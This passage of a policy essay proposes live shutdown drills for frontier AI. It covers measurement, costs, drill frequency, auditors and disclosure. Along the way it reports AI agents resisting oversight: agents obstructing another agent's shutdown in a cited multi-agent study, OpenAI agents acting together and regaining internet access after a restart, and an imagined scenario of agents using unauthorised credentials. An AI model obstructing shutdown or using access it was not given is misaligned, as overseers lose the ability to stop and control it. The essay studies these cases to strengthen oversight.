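Next, somebody writes a scenario, which determines the warning signs that staff practise recognising. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned blog post for risk managers, objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgment rather than measurement. The post relies on summaries of both plans, but the "compelling evidence" that California would reportedly require is also hard to measure. The post recommends that organisations define observable signals, such as a model acting outside its test environment. In the imagined exercise, a security tool reports at 2:20 on a Sunday morning that internal agents are using a password nobody gave them.

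At least one scenario should have other agents interfere with a shutdown. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September 2026 paper described in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, tested whether one agent would obstruct the shutdown of another. Across 17 models, this happened in 38.3 percent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. These controlled experiments don't show that any model would resist a real shutdown, but a company that practised on one agent at a time would not see whether its agents obstruct each other's shutdown.

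Somebody then has to order the stop, and a company may have a working command that nobody on duty feels entitled to use. In *The Law of Stop*, another paper that Financial Express describes, Oren Perez examined 1,400 AI incidents and analyzed 1,213 of them. Roughly 80 percent of those had no usable stop, and in four out of five such cases the missing element was legal, not technical. These proportions depend on how Perez classified the incidents, many of which presumably did not involve frontier developers.

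The Kill Switch Act identifies the official who can give a company an order, but not the employee who must act on it. A rule should therefore require the company to name a decision-maker and a deputy, as Bureau of AI suggests, and the decision-maker should be unreachable in some exercises. The Act also doesn't explain how an employee who received an order in the middle of the night would know it was real. A forged order would be an easy way to take a competitor's service offline, so staff should practise checking where an order came from.

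Customers need to hear about the stop too. The Kill Switch Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company to tell users about an order and how it might affect them. An exercise could show how many users such a message reaches. Deciding how much warning to give before the exercise is harder, because announcing the exact hour also lets the company's own staff prepare. One compromise is to announce a two-week window to everyone and disclose the hour only to customers whose services affect people's safety. None of the proposals addresses advance warning, since none expressly requires live drills.

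The staff now issue the real commands, while a controller who takes no part in the response records the times. The controller also needs the power to call off the exercise if it starts to do damage. A rule should specify that an exercise called off early doesn't count as a pass. Otherwise, a company could call one off whenever failure looked likely.

Some shutdowns may eventually happen without a human decision. According to Reuters' *OpenAI is building ‘automated shutdown’ capabilities for AI tools*, OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing a system for this. A company with an automatic shutdown would have to test it separately from the manual one, checking that harmless activity doesn't trigger it and that staff can still shut the AI down by hand if it fails.

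Once the commands have run, the company has to confirm that nothing covered by the exercise is still active. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation checks that an agent has stopped all activity and can no longer access its systems. The access check matters because an agent that has stopped but still holds working passwords could start again. The article also says that agents must be tested while they work as a team, because in July OpenAI's agents did things together that a test of a single agent might have missed.

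The company should also check more than the agents themselves, since a payment instruction an agent has already sent may still go through. *AI's kill switch*, the Gulf News opinion article that gives this example, also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. In the imagined exercise, staff would check network traffic, the chips' power consumption and any queue of unfinished instructions. They should not rely only on the software that issued the stop command, because it may have no record of a job it missed.

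The Kill Switch Act would have officials verify that a company had carried out an order, but it sets no standard for what counts as proof. A rule on exercises could require evidence from at least two independent sources, such as the developer's own logs and the cloud company's usage records.

Restarting the systems after a shutdown requires a separate decision. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again within a day of the restart on July 7, so the person approving a restart should know why the agents misbehaved as well as whether the servers work. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to state the conditions for lifting an order, and participants in an exercise could practise meeting them. Neither that bill nor the Kill Switch Act specifies who at the company must approve a restart.

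The company then writes up its findings. Bureau of AI advises organisations to document how they can disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and "what breaks downstream". It also advises them to keep the results of failed tests and to write logs that an outsider can understand without the team's help. A rule would need to add a deadline and a recipient for the report.

Penalties could undermine this step. According to the same post, an updated version of the FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. If a failed drill counted as a near miss, companies would be penalised for discovering their own faults and would have good reason to design drills that nobody could fail. It would be better to penalise a company for hiding a failure or not fixing it.

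Finally, the company repairs the faults and repeats the steps that failed, and any others the repair might have affected. By adding only a few words to the Kill Switch Act, Congress could make the Act's 30-day excuse for technical defects depend on a successful retest.

### Four times to measure

A company that was slow to notice the problem needs a different remedy from one whose stop command failed, and the total length of the exercise, such as two hours, doesn't show which happened. Four measurements record the delays separately.

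| Measurement | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The forbidden activity begins | A person or a monitoring tool raises an alert |
| Time to decide | The alert is raised | Someone with authority, or an automatic rule, orders a stop |
| Time to stop | The order is given | The last job or agent in scope stops acting |
| Time to confirm | The last job or agent stops acting | The company has evidence that nothing in scope is still running |

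In the imagined exercise, the agents start using the password at 2:00 and the alert comes at 2:20. The deputy orders a stop at 2:41, the last agent appears to stop at 2:52, and staff finish their checks at 4:10. The company took 20 minutes to detect the problem, 21 to decide, 11 to stop the agents and 78 to confirm. The agents were active for 52 minutes in all.

Now suppose an engineer finds one more agent at 9:00 and stops it at 9:05. The actual time to stop was 6 hours and 24 minutes, and the confirmation at 4:10 was wrong. A false confirmation is worse than a slow one, because staff may restore passwords and network access while an agent is still running. The report should therefore keep the original figure next to the corrected one.

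Some exercises cannot produce all four measurements. A drill that begins with a manager's order measures only the time to stop and the time to confirm. To measure detection time, someone has to imitate forbidden activity harmlessly without telling the monitoring team. Detection is important to measure because it took about eight days in OpenAI's July incident, longer than any other stage.

No proposal sets a time limit for any of the four. SB 1047 used "promptly" and the Kill Switch Act uses "as soon as practicable". The FRONTIER Act would leave the timetable to each order. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is more exact but covers only the decision.

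A regulator would struggle to choose good limits now because there is so little published evidence about what is achievable. It could start by requiring companies to report all four times, then set limits after a year or two of results.

### Four systems to practise on

A training run is the easiest thing to stop without affecting anyone outside the company. Staff save a copy of the weights (a checkpoint), halt the job, confirm that the chips are idle, and then resume from the checkpoint. They should also try halting without saving first, because there may be no time to save in an emergency. Many large clusters restart failed jobs automatically, which is useful when a chip breaks but could undo a shutdown, so staff should wait to see whether the run restarts on its own. After resuming from the checkpoint, they compare the model's performance with its performance before the halt to check that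 the checkpoint was sound.

If the model is learning by using tools, a program left running in its training environment would count as a failure, even if every chip in the main cluster were idle.

For a public service, the company can practise the milder measures before a complete stop. It might move some users to an older model, then disable one capability of the newer model, and finally refuse all requests to the newer model in one region. Moving users tests whether the older model has enough servers to handle the traffic. If the company has reassigned those servers, it can't provide a fallback until it gets them back.

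Internal agents need the most thorough check for anything still running after a shutdown. Staff could stop the model from answering, shut down the harness (the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools), cancel the agent's passwords or cut its network connection. Each of these should work when the others fail, so the company should test them one at a time before using them together. It should also hold some drills during working hours, when more agents may be running, even though drills at night would disrupt fewer employees.

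The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in September, could eventually lead to a common test. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, it would have the standards agency NIST develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents. These could describe a stand-down drill, but would not by themselves require any company to hold one.

To stop a copy hosted by a partner cloud company, the developer has to contact the partner, prove that the request is genuine, and wait, so the time to stop includes the time the partner takes to decide. Both companies should keep a log, because the developer may think it gave a clear order while the partner's duty engineer spent an hour looking for someone who could approve it. They could use a test copy that serves no customers. This would check the contacts and the procedure, but not whether the partner can find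 every copy that customers use.

A rule would need to bind the cloud company too, or require the developer to secure that company's cooperation by contract. California's plan would reportedly have developers prepare their protocols with cloud providers, but press accounts of the plan include nothing about joint drills. Even a good joint drill would cover only the partners the developer knows about. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down.

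### Could a drill harm hospitals?

The most serious objection to live drills is that somebody may be relying on the model when it is stopped. A hospital might use it to summarise patients' records, or a water company to interpret alarms. The developer may not know, because the hospital could have bought its software from another firm that uses the model.

Critics of the proposed shutdown laws have raised a similar concern about real shutdowns. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that suddenly losing a model could disrupt business operations "overnight". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed, because large ones can afford to invest in a wide range of models. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also raises the risk to continuity, and notes that a company could protect itself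 with a backup system that switches immediately to another model.

These are also reasons to practise. Any online service can fail without warning, and the Commerce Department's action in June showed that a government can suddenly cut off access to a model. A hospital that could not cope with a ten-minute drill would fare much worse in a real shutdown, which might last for days. But that doesn't entitle a developer to endanger patients to find out whether a hospital can cope. The company can reduce the danger in three ways, each of which leaves something untested.

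| Type of test | What the company does | What it fails to test |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Stops the model briefly for a few users or one region | Whether the command works everywhere at once, and whether staff could cut off the users they spared |
| Staged | Slows the model, restricts it and stops it on separate days, or stops one region after another | Whether staff can do all of this quickly, and whether agents move to regions that are still running |
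| Fallback | Moves users to an older model, then stops the newer one | How users manage without a substitute, for example if both models have the same fault |

A partial test usually leaves out hospitals, since the company can choose whom to include. Over time, the excluded accounts may become the least tested part of the shutdown. A developer might also hesitate longest to shut them off in an emergency, even if an agent were operating through one of them. The developer could at least ask these customers to volunteer to switch over at a time they choose, with their own staff ready to take over.

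The fallback test is probably the most valuable for customers, because it checks the arrangement that would protect them. It can still cause harm if the older model makes more mistakes or lacks a feature their software needs. A developer should try it first with customers who can tolerate errors and only later with hospitals. The developer and each hospital should agree in advance on when to switch back.

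A rule could combine these methods by requiring complete stops of training runs and internal agents, which would mostly disrupt the developer, and a mix of partial and fallback tests for public models. Hospitals and similar users could take part in a tabletop exercise on the total loss of the service. A simultaneous worldwide stop would remain untested, but requiring one for practice would be hard to justify while so little is known about who would be harmed. The developer should state plainly in its report that nobody has tried such a stop.

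TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, an interview with the lawyer Nikki Bhargava, suggests a practical way to get customers' consent to drills. Some companies already ask AI suppliers for a contractual right to intervene if a system misbehaves. In the same negotiations, the two sides could agree on how often the supplier may interrupt the service for a drill and how much notice it must give.

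### What would it cost to halt a training run?

The cost in computing depends on how many chips stand idle, what an hour on each is worth and how much time the drill wastes. Assume a run on 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each. Also assume that the company saves a checkpoint every half-hour, so that a halt at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average, and that restarting takes two hours:

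100,000 × $2 × (0.25 + 2) = $450,000

Four such drills a year would cost $1.8 million. All the inputs to this estimate are assumptions, not figures from a developer's accounts.

| Assumptions | Cost per drill | Four drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $450,000 | $1.8 million |
| Half-hour restart | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Eight-hour restart | $1.65 million | $6.6 million |
| $4 per accelerator-hour | $900,000 | $3.6 million |
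| One extra hour halted, to confirm the stop | $650,000 | $2.6 million |
| 10,000 accelerators | $45,000 | $180,000 |
| 200,000 accelerators at $4, eight-hour restart and one extra hour halted | $7.4 million | $29.6 million |

A longer restart time raises the cost more than any other single change. The company can shorten restarts with practice, which would also save money whenever a hardware fault interrupted the run.

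The drills would take up little of the cluster's time. In the base case, four drills would waste nine hours a year, or about 0.1 percent of the time available, whatever the chips cost. The most expensive case in the table would waste about 0.4 percent. A company could reduce the lost time by holding a drill just before planned maintenance, although staff would then find it easier to guess the date.

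Staff time would add $60,000 to these figures if 40 people spent a day on the exercise at an assumed $1,500 each. Building the shutdown capability could cost much more. Bhargava told TechTarget that this would be "costly and burdensome", especially for existing technology that lacks it, but she gave no figures. However, that expense comes from the duty to have a stop mechanism, and a company that had already built one would not pay it again for each drill.

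A drill on a public service has a different cost because it can interrupt customers' use. A service that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $2.3 million an hour. Stopping it for 15 minutes in a region that supplied 5 percent of its revenue would put less than $30,000 of sales at risk, and subscribers would probably keep paying. Customers could lose much more, and their losses would not appear in the developer's accounts.

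### How many drills are enough?

A few successful drills are weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose that a shutdown procedure fails in some fixed share of attempts, *p*, and that each drill is an independent trial under the same conditions. The chance of passing *n* drills in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that a perfect record cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

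*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still consistent with the record | Computing cost at $450,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $450,000 |
| 4 | 53% | $1.8 million |
| 12 | 22% | $5.4 million |
| 29 | 10% | $13.1 million |
| 59 | 5% | $26.6 million |

After a year of quarterly drills without a failure, the procedure's true failure rate could still be as high as about one half, though it may well be much lower. Four passes are therefore far too little evidence for a regulator to call the mechanism reliable.

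Real drills don't fully meet the formula's assumptions. If the same engineer runs the same script on the same cluster four times, the drills are not really independent, and the company has learned less than the formula implies. Passing on a planned date also doesn't show how staff would perform in an emergency. But engineers learn more from a drill than whether it passed. If they see that a command nearly missed a server, they can fix the problem and reasonably expect the next attempt to be more likely to work. Any large change to the software or the staff makes older results less relevant.

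A company could run many cheap tests alongside a few expensive ones. With the base-case timings, each halt of a job using 1,000 accelerators would cost $4,500, so 59 halts would cost about $266,000. These tests would give good evidence about whether the basic command works, but none about faults that appear only on a full-size cluster or about whether the deputy answers the phone.

A reasonable rule might therefore require an automated weekly halt of a small job and a live drill each quarter, rotating through the four kinds of system. Once a year, the company would run an unannounced exercise covering everything from the first warning sign to the restart. It would also have to retest the mechanism after any major change to its clusters, its agents' software or its hosting contracts, without waiting for the next scheduled drill.

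## Who would witness the exercises and judge the results?

No obvious candidate for judging a shutdown exercise has all four of the qualities needed, which are access to the systems, technical skill, independence and the power to order repairs. The developer's engineers know the systems best but have a stake in passing. Government officials have no such stake, but most of them would see only what the company chose to show them.

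California's November recommendations come closest to naming a witness, since independent verification organizations (IVOs) would reportedly test shutdown procedures. California's new law on IVOs does not mention a shutdown test, and neither does the official digest of its companion law on AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act's rules for outside assessment don't mention one either, so an assessor would have to decide to include one.

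| Possible witness | Legal basis or proposal | Access to systems | Technical skill | Independence | Power to require repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Company policy | Full | Highest | None | Managers can order them |
| Paid auditors | Illinois SB 315; FRONTIER Act | Broad under the FRONTIER Act | Varies by firm | Developer chooses and pays | Can only recommend |
| IVOs | SB 813 (voluntary); FRONTIER Act and California's plan (mandatory) | By agreement under SB 813; broad under the FRONTIER Act | Government checks it | Conflict rules, but developer usually pays | None under SB 813; some federal backing under the FRONTIER Act |
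| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges; an option in California's September order | Unsettled | Strong on model behaviour | Depend on the host company | None under the pledges |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53; California's plan | Written reports | Strong on emergencies, not on AI | High | None under SB 53 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | AI Kill Switch Act | Documents and testimony; inspection after an order | Strong on cybersecurity | High | Rules and fines, through Homeland Security |
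| National AI safety institutes | Voluntary agreements | Whatever developers allow | Strong on model testing | High, but access depends on goodwill | None |

### Insiders and paid auditors

The company's staff will take part in any exercise and can start repairs the same day. An internal audit team that reports to the board could keep the log. But honest insiders can still make mistakes. In July, OpenAI's insiders missed a version of a model that was still running, and an internal auditor working from the same list of jobs might well have missed it too.

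Paid auditors are the usual answer to the question of who should judge the exercises. Illinois SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor under that law would have the best reason to examine a drill if the developer had promised one in its published safety framework.

In the annual audit proposed by the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would describe any material departures from the developer's framework and recommend improvements. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill would require auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. An auditor could recommend that the developer repair a faulty stop command, but could not require it.

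The audit clause lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. A witness who can't write down when each job stopped would have to rely on the company's log. A rule on shutdown exercises should therefore let the witness keep an independent record of times, even if that record has to stay on the company's premises.

### California's two auditor laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state.

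Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must set requirements and criteria for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028. Newsom's September executive order moved some of the two laws' deadlines up by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a model "in operation", employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. "In operation" fits a model in use better than an unfinished training run, so the agency might never ask whether an applicant knows how to check that a run has stopped.

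The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO, but it gives them an incentive to do so. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The agency must convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify such standards. If they settled on a standard for shutdown tests, a developer could use a good result as evidence in court. A developer that had never held a test would not have that evidence, but it would not be breaking the law.

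SB 813 gives an IVO no power to make a developer repair anything. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but not on what it found at particular companies. The state could therefore learn that an IVO runs shutdown tests without learning that a developer failed one.

Before the bill passed, BSA, a software industry group, complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs. For shutdown exercises, two useful qualifications would be experience operating large computing clusters and experience evaluating emergency drills. The agency could add both to its criteria without a new law.

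AB 1405 is stricter about who may audit. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to *AB 1405* (2026) in CalMatters' legislation database. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. An engineer who wrote a developer's stop script could not join an audit firm and approve the script six months later. According to Mondaq, auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, which would let a later auditor see whether the same fault kept recurring.

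These rules may not apply to a shutdown exercise, because they cover only audits that assess controls "necessary for compliance with state law". State law does not currently require a shutdown mechanism, so an unregistered consultant could probably witness a voluntary drill. The rules would more plausibly apply if the developer had promised the drill in its SB 53 framework. If the Legislature made demonstrations mandatory, as the November recommendations propose, the rules would almost certainly cover audits of them.

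### How the FRONTIER Act's IVOs would work

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) as well as an auditor. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, including those on models used only internally, and would have a right of access to the company's staff, records and systems.

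Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its assessment plan was adequate. This review is the most practical place to introduce shutdown tests. The Act does not mention them, but the Under Secretary could refuse a plan in which the IVO never watched a developer stop a model.

Suppose an IVO watches a drill and finds that the stop command missed a copy hosted by a cloud partner. Several steps would follow:

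1. The IVO includes the fault and a recommended repair in its assessment report, which it must produce at least every six months. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot get the finding softened before the government reads it.
2. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
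4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion.

The Under Secretary could then order a further assessment to check the repair, which could include repeating the drill. A developer that did not respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. It is less clear whether the developer would have to make the repair. The Act requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but those rules are mainly about IVOs, and the IVO might be the one that has to take the corrective action. Congress could settle this by adding the words "by the developer".

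The Act also gives an IVO a good reason to record the problems it finds. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But people harmed by an AI catastrophe could sue the IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Losing the licence would therefore be the main deterrent to careless work, and a government with only two or three IVOs to choose from might hesitate to revoke a licence.

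Developers would not need an IVO until at least a year after the government licensed the first one that could take on a client. For at least the first year after enactment, therefore, an IVO could witness a drill only if the developer invited it.

Gillian Hadfield, an adviser on California's report who helped develop the IVO model, defended private verifiers in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), writing about an earlier draft of the federal bill. She argues that the government can't simply run the tests itself because they don't exist yet, and that a market for verification would attract the money and talent to invent them.

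This argument is stronger for some parts of a shutdown exercise than for others. Testing whether a model would resist being switched off is an open research problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluation results may reveal little beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said the results become less dependable as evaluators move from one model to several interacting agents. But a competent data-centre engineer could already check whether 100,000 chips have gone idle, and a public agency could hire one to do so.

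### Evaluators inside the company

In the White House accord of September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A shutdown exercise is arguably a safety practice, but NPR's account of the accord does not mention one. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could leave shutdown out of the evaluator's assignment without breaking any law.

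Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed to do the same. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the funding, level of access and reporting structure were still undecided. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, but its reported statement does not mention shutdown tests.

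An embedded evaluator could watch an unannounced drill or the response to a real alert, such as the one OpenAI's on-call staff received in June. A visiting auditor would miss these, and on a scheduled visit would see only the staff on duty that day, usually after they had prepared.

For that to work, employees must be willing to talk to the evaluator. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to engage with third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer who is afraid will not volunteer that the stop command failed on the first attempt.

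A developer could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing before an exercise on what its staff may tell the witness and which records they may share. Legal protection would also help. CalMatters reports that California's recommendations would extend existing whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Covering contractors matters because some of the people who run a developer's computing clusters may work for other firms.

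### Government witnesses

California's Office of Emergency Services knows how to run and judge exercises, but it has little information about what happens inside AI companies. Under SB 53, it receives incident reports and large developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Developers send the summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These documents may not show how long a company takes to stop a training run.

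The Office would be well suited to judge every part of an exercise except the technical shutdown. Its staff could assess whether the right people answered the phone, whether anyone warned the hospitals and whether the person in charge had the authority to act. They would need an engineer to confirm that the model had stopped.

CISA has more relevant technical experience. It would help write the shutdown rules under the AI Kill Switch Act, and it could use what it learned from watching a drill in the next annual revision. But its department would order real shutdowns, so CISA might be reluctant to report that a mechanism it had accepted did not work. A second agency or an IVO could check its conclusions.

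The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute test models, but neither can make a developer cooperate. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI works through voluntary agreements and focuses largely on national security risks. Either institute would be well placed to design the hardest part of an exercise, in which AI agents try to obstruct the shutdown, and share it with whoever conducts the drill.

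All these bodies would have to compete with developers for staff. Hatheway writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go to the private sector. An agency that borrowed company engineers would gain skill but lose some independence. It could limit that loss by using engineers from cloud companies or universities for the basic checks, which do not require expertise in frontier models.

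### "Soft pressure" and how to reduce it

CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, a staff member at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, who might otherwise stop working with them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

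Soft pressure on an auditor matters most when the result is open to interpretation. For example, an engineer might find one agent still running five hours after the developer declared a shutdown complete. The developer might say that the agent belonged to a different project and was outside the scope of the exercise. An auditor hoping for next year's contract has a reason to accept that explanation, and might do so without consciously favouring the client.

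A company can also influence the result without pressuring anyone, by deciding what the auditor looks at. OpenAI did this when it limited METR and Redwood's review to a single week. In an exercise, the witness should choose the system, the scenario and the time, within safety limits agreed beforehand.

California's report and the FRONTIER Act both favour licensing auditors as a remedy. The state or federal government would check an auditor's independence and expertise, and could later withdraw its licence. Licensing should exclude firms with obvious conflicts of interest, and may help an honest auditor resist pressure from a client by pointing to the licence it could lose. But developers would still hire their auditors, and each auditor would still depend on what may be only a handful of customers.

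The California report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to CalMatters. This deals with soft pressure more directly, because a developer could not drop an auditor for giving it a bad result. The state would then need enough expertise to match auditors to companies, and enough auditors to have a choice. Hadfield says the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If one had recently advised a developer and another was busy, the state might have nobody suitable left. Regular rotation would also require each new auditor to learn the company's systems from the beginning, which is a reason to make assignments last two or three years.

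Payment is a separate problem. SB 813 allows an IVO to accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fees don't depend on the outcome. This rule prevents an auditor from charging for a passing result, but the auditor still depends on repeat business. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the difficulty, "as always, is money", because evaluators need a workable source of income.

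Developers could instead pay into a public fund that chose and paid the auditors. California's report recommends a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project, and developers would still pay their auditors directly. Legislators could redirect part of that money to pay for assigned auditors. A public fund would achieve less if developers still chose their own auditors, because they could pick the most lenient firm and have the fund pay it.

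Even a well-paid, state-assigned auditor can do little if the company withholds information. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to describe in its report any material limit on its access. For an exercise, this should mean listing each system whose shutdown the witness asked to see and the company refused to show.

### How much to publish

Publishing the results would let customers and outside researchers judge a developer's readiness, but it could also help an attacker. A full report might reveal which clusters the stop command failed to reach, which alerts staff ignored and how to imitate a genuine shutdown order. Hostile governments, criminals or an AI agent with web access could use that information.

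The AI Kill Switch Act includes an exemption from freedom-of-information laws, so a journalist or a hospital that relied on the model probably could not obtain the record of a failed drill from Homeland Security. The Act does not stop a company from publishing its own result, but a company that had done badly would have little reason to.

The FRONTIER Act would also exempt IVO reports from the federal freedom-of-information law. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would make the developer publish a summary and an edited copy within 30 days. The developer could remove details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which surely include a stop mechanism, but only as far as reasonably necessary. It would also have to explain the character of each omission. If officials thought it had removed too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the edits. This is a better balance than the Kill Switch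 Act's, although a developer could try to use the exception to hide that it had failed, as well as the technical reason for the failure.

A rule on exercises could prevent that by listing what a company must always publish: the date, the kind of system, the four response times, who witnessed the exercise and whether it passed. Commands, contact details and detection methods could stay secret. If a fault was still unfixed and even revealing that it existed would help an attacker, the regulator could allow a short delay with a fixed release date. Customers whose services affect people's safety should hear privately before then.

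Companies might choose easier exercises if the results were published, since a failure would be embarrassing. That is another reason for the witness to choose the scenario. Regulators could also publish combined results for the whole industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would report anonymised information about critical safety incidents to Congress each year, and could do the same for drills.

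### What nuclear plants do

Federal rules require US nuclear plants to hold a major emergency exercise in front of government evaluators at least every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges the plant's response, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges how well state and local authorities protect the people nearby. The plant must correct the weaknesses that evaluators find, and the NRC can require another exercise if the first was too poor to show that the emergency plan works.

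The division of work would suit AI. Engineers from an IVO or CISA could judge whether the model had stopped, and emergency officials could judge the effect on hospitals and other services. AI regulators could also adopt the fixed schedule and the duty to correct weaknesses. Legislators could shorten the two-year interval, which is too long for a developer that replaces its models several times a year.

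The NRC's power over plant operators would be harder to copy. A nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence, and the NRC can shut down a plant it considers unsafe. US law does not require a licence to train a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would forbid large developers from building or operating one without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement would cover matters such as ownership and contact details, not emergency readiness.

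Nuclear operators usually rehearse in a replica control room while the real reactor keeps running. They can trust the replica because the plant changes slowly and engineers understand how it behaves. An AI developer can build a replica of its computing cluster, but the real one may have new hardware and new AI agents within weeks. Evaluators would therefore need to see some real systems stop, which nuclear evaluators rarely ask to see.
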